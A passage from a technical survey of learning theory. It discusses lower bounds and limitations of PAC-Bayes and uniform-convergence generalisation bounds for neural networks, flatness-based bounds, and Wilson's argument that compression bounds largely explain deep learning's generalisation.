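Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies to bounds that derandomise the basic PAC-Bayes theorem. It does not make the theorem itself, which covers a stochastic network, vacuous. In their linear example, they prove that bounds using margins are at least about $1-3.5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small true error. For bounds that add the change in loss caused by the noise, they prove only a lower limit of $0.22-\varepsilon$. They call PAC-Bayes bounds "nearly vacuous" in these settings, but they prove this only for the margin-based kind.

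The linear example shows why the stochastic case is different. Suppose the prior is centred at zero, with width $\sqrt m/2$ on the signal weights and 0.1 on the noise weights. The theorem allows this use of knowledge about the source. The posterior has the same widths, and its mean equals the learned values for the signal weights and zero for the noise weights. The divergence is then only 8 nats, and with 10,000 examples the bound is about 0.0025.

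This posterior omits everything the classifier memorised. If we centre it on the trained weights instead, the noise must be small enough not to swamp the signal of 4. Limiting its effect on the output to a standard deviation of 2 requires about 128 nats per training example. The small bound therefore applies to the classifier without what it memorised, not to the one that training produced. Dziugaite and Roy also had to move the mean away from the SGD solution to get bounds as tight as theirs. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression, further optimisation and added noise may all have improved bounds by suppressing such fluctuations.

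### Replacing the trained network with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply uniform convergence to a related predictor. For trained weights $w$ and a surrogate $Q$,

$$e(w)-\hat e(w) = \big[e(w)-e(Q)\big] + \big[e(Q)-\hat e(Q)\big] + \big[\hat e(Q)-\hat e(w)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle bracketed term. A good surrogate fits the training data slightly worse than the trained network but does about as well on new data.

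One of their examples imitates the construction above. The inputs are strings of, for example, 100 bits, and the label records whether at most half the bits are ones. The learned classifier is right on every string except the exact opposites of training strings, so with 1,000 examples it errs on at most 1,000 of the $2^{100}$ strings. But a classifier learned from the opposite strings would get every training example wrong, so uniform convergence fails. The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training string and redraws them at random for every prediction, which makes it unlikely to err on any particular string. Negrea and colleagues' bound on the original classifier's expected gap is 0.94 for $k = 14$ and falls to 0.014 for $k = 20$, when a fifth of each training string is discarded.

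Their other example is linear regression with more features than training examples. The surrogate learns from the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The analysis essentially recovers a known result by Peter Bartlett and colleagues under the same conditions. An earlier version claimed slightly weaker conditions, but its proof contained an error. Uniform convergence accounts for only part of the gap here, because the surrogate's extra training error does not vanish with more data.

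Negrea and colleagues warn that the decomposition can become a tautology. If the surrogate ignores the training data completely, the formula reduces to the gap equalling itself, much like Peng and colleagues' bound. For a deep network, the noisy network is a natural surrogate. PAC-Bayes bounds the middle bracket, and the last can be computed from the training data. However, there is no proof that the trained network does at least as well as the noisy one on new data. It did on MNIST, but establishing this required a test set.

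### A learnable problem without a PAC-Bayes bound

*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that PAC-Bayes bounds can fail on one of the easiest learning problems, finding a threshold on a line. Points are negative up to the threshold and positive beyond it. Fewer than 50 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that any threshold that fits them has an error below 1/4, whatever distribution they are drawn from.

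Livni and Moran prove that, for every learning algorithm and sample size, there is a noiseless data distribution for which the PAC-Bayes bound can fail to guarantee low error. With probability at least 1/16, either the divergence between posterior and prior exceeds a limit set in advance, however large, or the error is above 1/4. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

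To see why, suppose the algorithm puts the threshold at one of its training examples, which can fall on any of $n$ points. The threshold then moves with the sample, and no prior can give a high probability to all its possible positions. Rounding the threshold to a coarse grid would help unless all the data lie between two grid points. Livni and Moran extend this argument to all algorithms using Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. For every algorithm, there is a set of points on which its output depends almost only on the order of the examples, and the difficult source draws its data from that set.

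The order of choices matters because the data distribution is chosen after the algorithm. Livni and Moran point out that if the input distribution is known in advance, a short list of thresholds is enough, and a uniform prior over that list gives a small divergence.

The result also matters little at ordinary numerical precision. A uniform prior over all 64-bit thresholds gives a divergence of at most 44 nats, so 1,000 examples are enough for a bound of 0.05. Livni and Moran's lower bound on the number of examples that PAC-Bayes needs grows only as $\log^* n$, the number of times one must take the logarithm to reduce $n$ to 1. For $n = 2^{65{,}536}$, $\log^* n$ is 5.

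According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper used far from the tightest form of the bound and studied a one-dimensional problem of little practical interest. Livni and Moran answered that the tighter kl form can fail too, and that the result covers any family containing one-dimensional thresholds. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to every family with infinite Littlestone dimension, meaning that an adversary can force any number of mistakes on a learner that predicts one example at a time. Neural networks with real-valued weights contain thresholds, so no PAC-Bayes analysis of them can cover every source of data, but the theorem does not rule out a small bound on a particular source such as MNIST.

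### No bound is tight for every source

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, Michael Gastpar and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, that a bound be close to the true error for every algorithm and every source of data. They call such a bound uniformly tight, and prove that no bound computed from only the training set and the learned network can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting.

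Suppose each image in a huge collection is labelled by a coin toss, and an algorithm is given a small sample. If the algorithm tosses new coins for the images it has not seen, its error is about 1/2. If it happens to be an algorithm that always outputs this particular labelling, its error is 0. The training set and the learned classifier have the same joint distribution in both cases, so the bound cannot distinguish them. A bound that is valid in the first case must therefore be far too high in the second.

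Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that may depend on the algorithm. They prove that if an algorithm performs well on certain sources, no such bound can be tight for it on all sources. An algorithm that learns nothing and always returns the same classifier does have a tight bound on every source, because its training set works as a test set.

Gastpar and colleagues' results don't apply to a held-out test set, because it brings in new examples. A PAC-Bayes bound can also be fairly tight on the data sources that matter and loose on others. On MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy's bound was much closer to the true error for the true labels than for random ones. The prior has to encode which sources are plausible, which is consistent with Picard-Weibel and colleagues' finding that the best possible bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to good networks. Gastpar and colleagues' results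 also have little bearing on ranking, because a measure can order networks correctly without being close to their errors.

### Bounds that depend only on flatness

Vardhan and colleagues study what flatness alone can guarantee. They use $m = d$ training examples whose inputs have $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space (a "multi-index model"). They measure the Hessian trace of a two-layer network after rescaling each hidden unit to make the network as flat as possible, which addresses Dinh and colleagues' objection.

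For rectified linear units, the smallest possible trace is $\sqrt d$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Networks whose hidden weights are nearly perpendicular to the relevant directions generalise badly, and their trace is at least $\sqrt{dm}$. With $d = m = 10{,}000$, the two values are 100 and 10,000. Rescaling can make a good network look sharp, but it cannot make these bad networks as flat as the flattest ones.

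Vardhan and colleagues conclude that a bound covering every equally flat network that fits the data must be vacuous once the trace reaches $\sqrt{dm}$. Their theorem does not quite prove this, because it shows that the bad networks are at least that sharp, whereas the conclusion needs a bad network that is no sharper. Their estimates for the hidden units show that such a network exists. If the hidden weights are random and perpendicular to the relevant directions, output weights whose absolute values sum to about $\sqrt m$ can fit the data, which gives a trace of about $\sqrt{dm}$.

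For ordinary rectified linear units, a bound that uses only the trace is vacuous even at the smallest trace that a network fitting the data can have. As the previous section explained, a network can memorise the training data by reserving one hidden unit for each example. Suppose a single rectified linear unit with weights of length 1 generated the labels. When rescaled to be as flat as possible, that unit has a trace of about $\sqrt d$. The memorising network has a trace of twice the average of $\|x\||y|$, or about $0.8\sqrt d$. This makes it flatter than the unit that generated the labels, and no network that fits the data can have a smaller trace.

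A limitation that Vardhan and colleagues state themselves explains this conflict with their main theorem. Their results hold with high probability for a single network, and extending them to all the flattest networks would require a union bound over a set of unknown size. The estimates are reliable for hidden weights chosen without using the training data, as the PAC-Bayes theorem requires of a prior, but the memorising network's hidden weights are chosen to fit the training examples.

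When the hidden weights are fixed in advance, the flattest networks are guaranteed to have no single dominant output weight, and their excess loss shrinks as a power of $m$. This guarantee requires very small label noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise must have a standard deviation below about 0.00007 for labels of typical size 1, ignoring constants.

The experiments also used random hidden weights. With 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the flattest network generalised for quadratic and leaky rectified linear units (which let through a small signal for negative inputs). With ordinary rectified linear units, it failed to generalise when the labels depended on one direction through a similar unit, but succeeded when they depended on five directions. It also failed to generalise on a target that two-layer networks cannot approximate well.

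The stability of gradient descent at least partly explains why training reaches flat solutions. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, the distance grows and training cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore excludes minima with a curvature above 20. The other half of Dziugaite and Roy's criterion is still missing. According to Vardhan and colleagues, the only bound based on this kind of stability that applies to their setting has an excess loss of order $d^{-1/d}$, which is 0.95 for $d = 100$ and approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

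### Wilson's case that the puzzle is mostly solved

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-authored several of the compression bounds, is more optimistic. He argues in the 2025 position paper *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds already explain much of the behaviour that people find puzzling in deep networks. Countable-hypothesis bounds, like the code-length bounds, assign a prior probability to each possible function.

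On this view, even a very flexible family of functions can generalise well if it is combined with a soft preference for simpler functions that fit the data. A rule that fits 50,000 labels and takes 10,000 bits to describe has a bound of 0.13, while one that has to store random labels has a bound no better than guessing. Both rules can belong to the same family, and its number of weights appears in neither calculation. Wilson points out that the same is true outside neural networks. A high-degree polynomial can fit pure noise, but it still generalises well on simple data if its penalty grows with the degree.

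Livni and Moran's theorem and Gastpar and colleagues' results do little to weaken this position, because a preference for simplicity is an assumption about the data source, and nobody expects it to suit every source. Nagarajan and Kolter's example is a more serious problem. Their trained classifier contains a copy of the training noise, so it has no short description, although the version with the noise removed does. Wilson's argument is therefore strongest where the compressed model behaves almost like the original, as with language models whose weights have been rounded.

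Countable-hypothesis bounds also do not explain why training found a network with a short description. Experiments by Lotfi and colleagues suggest that the architecture is part of the reason and that the randomness of SGD is not the main reason.
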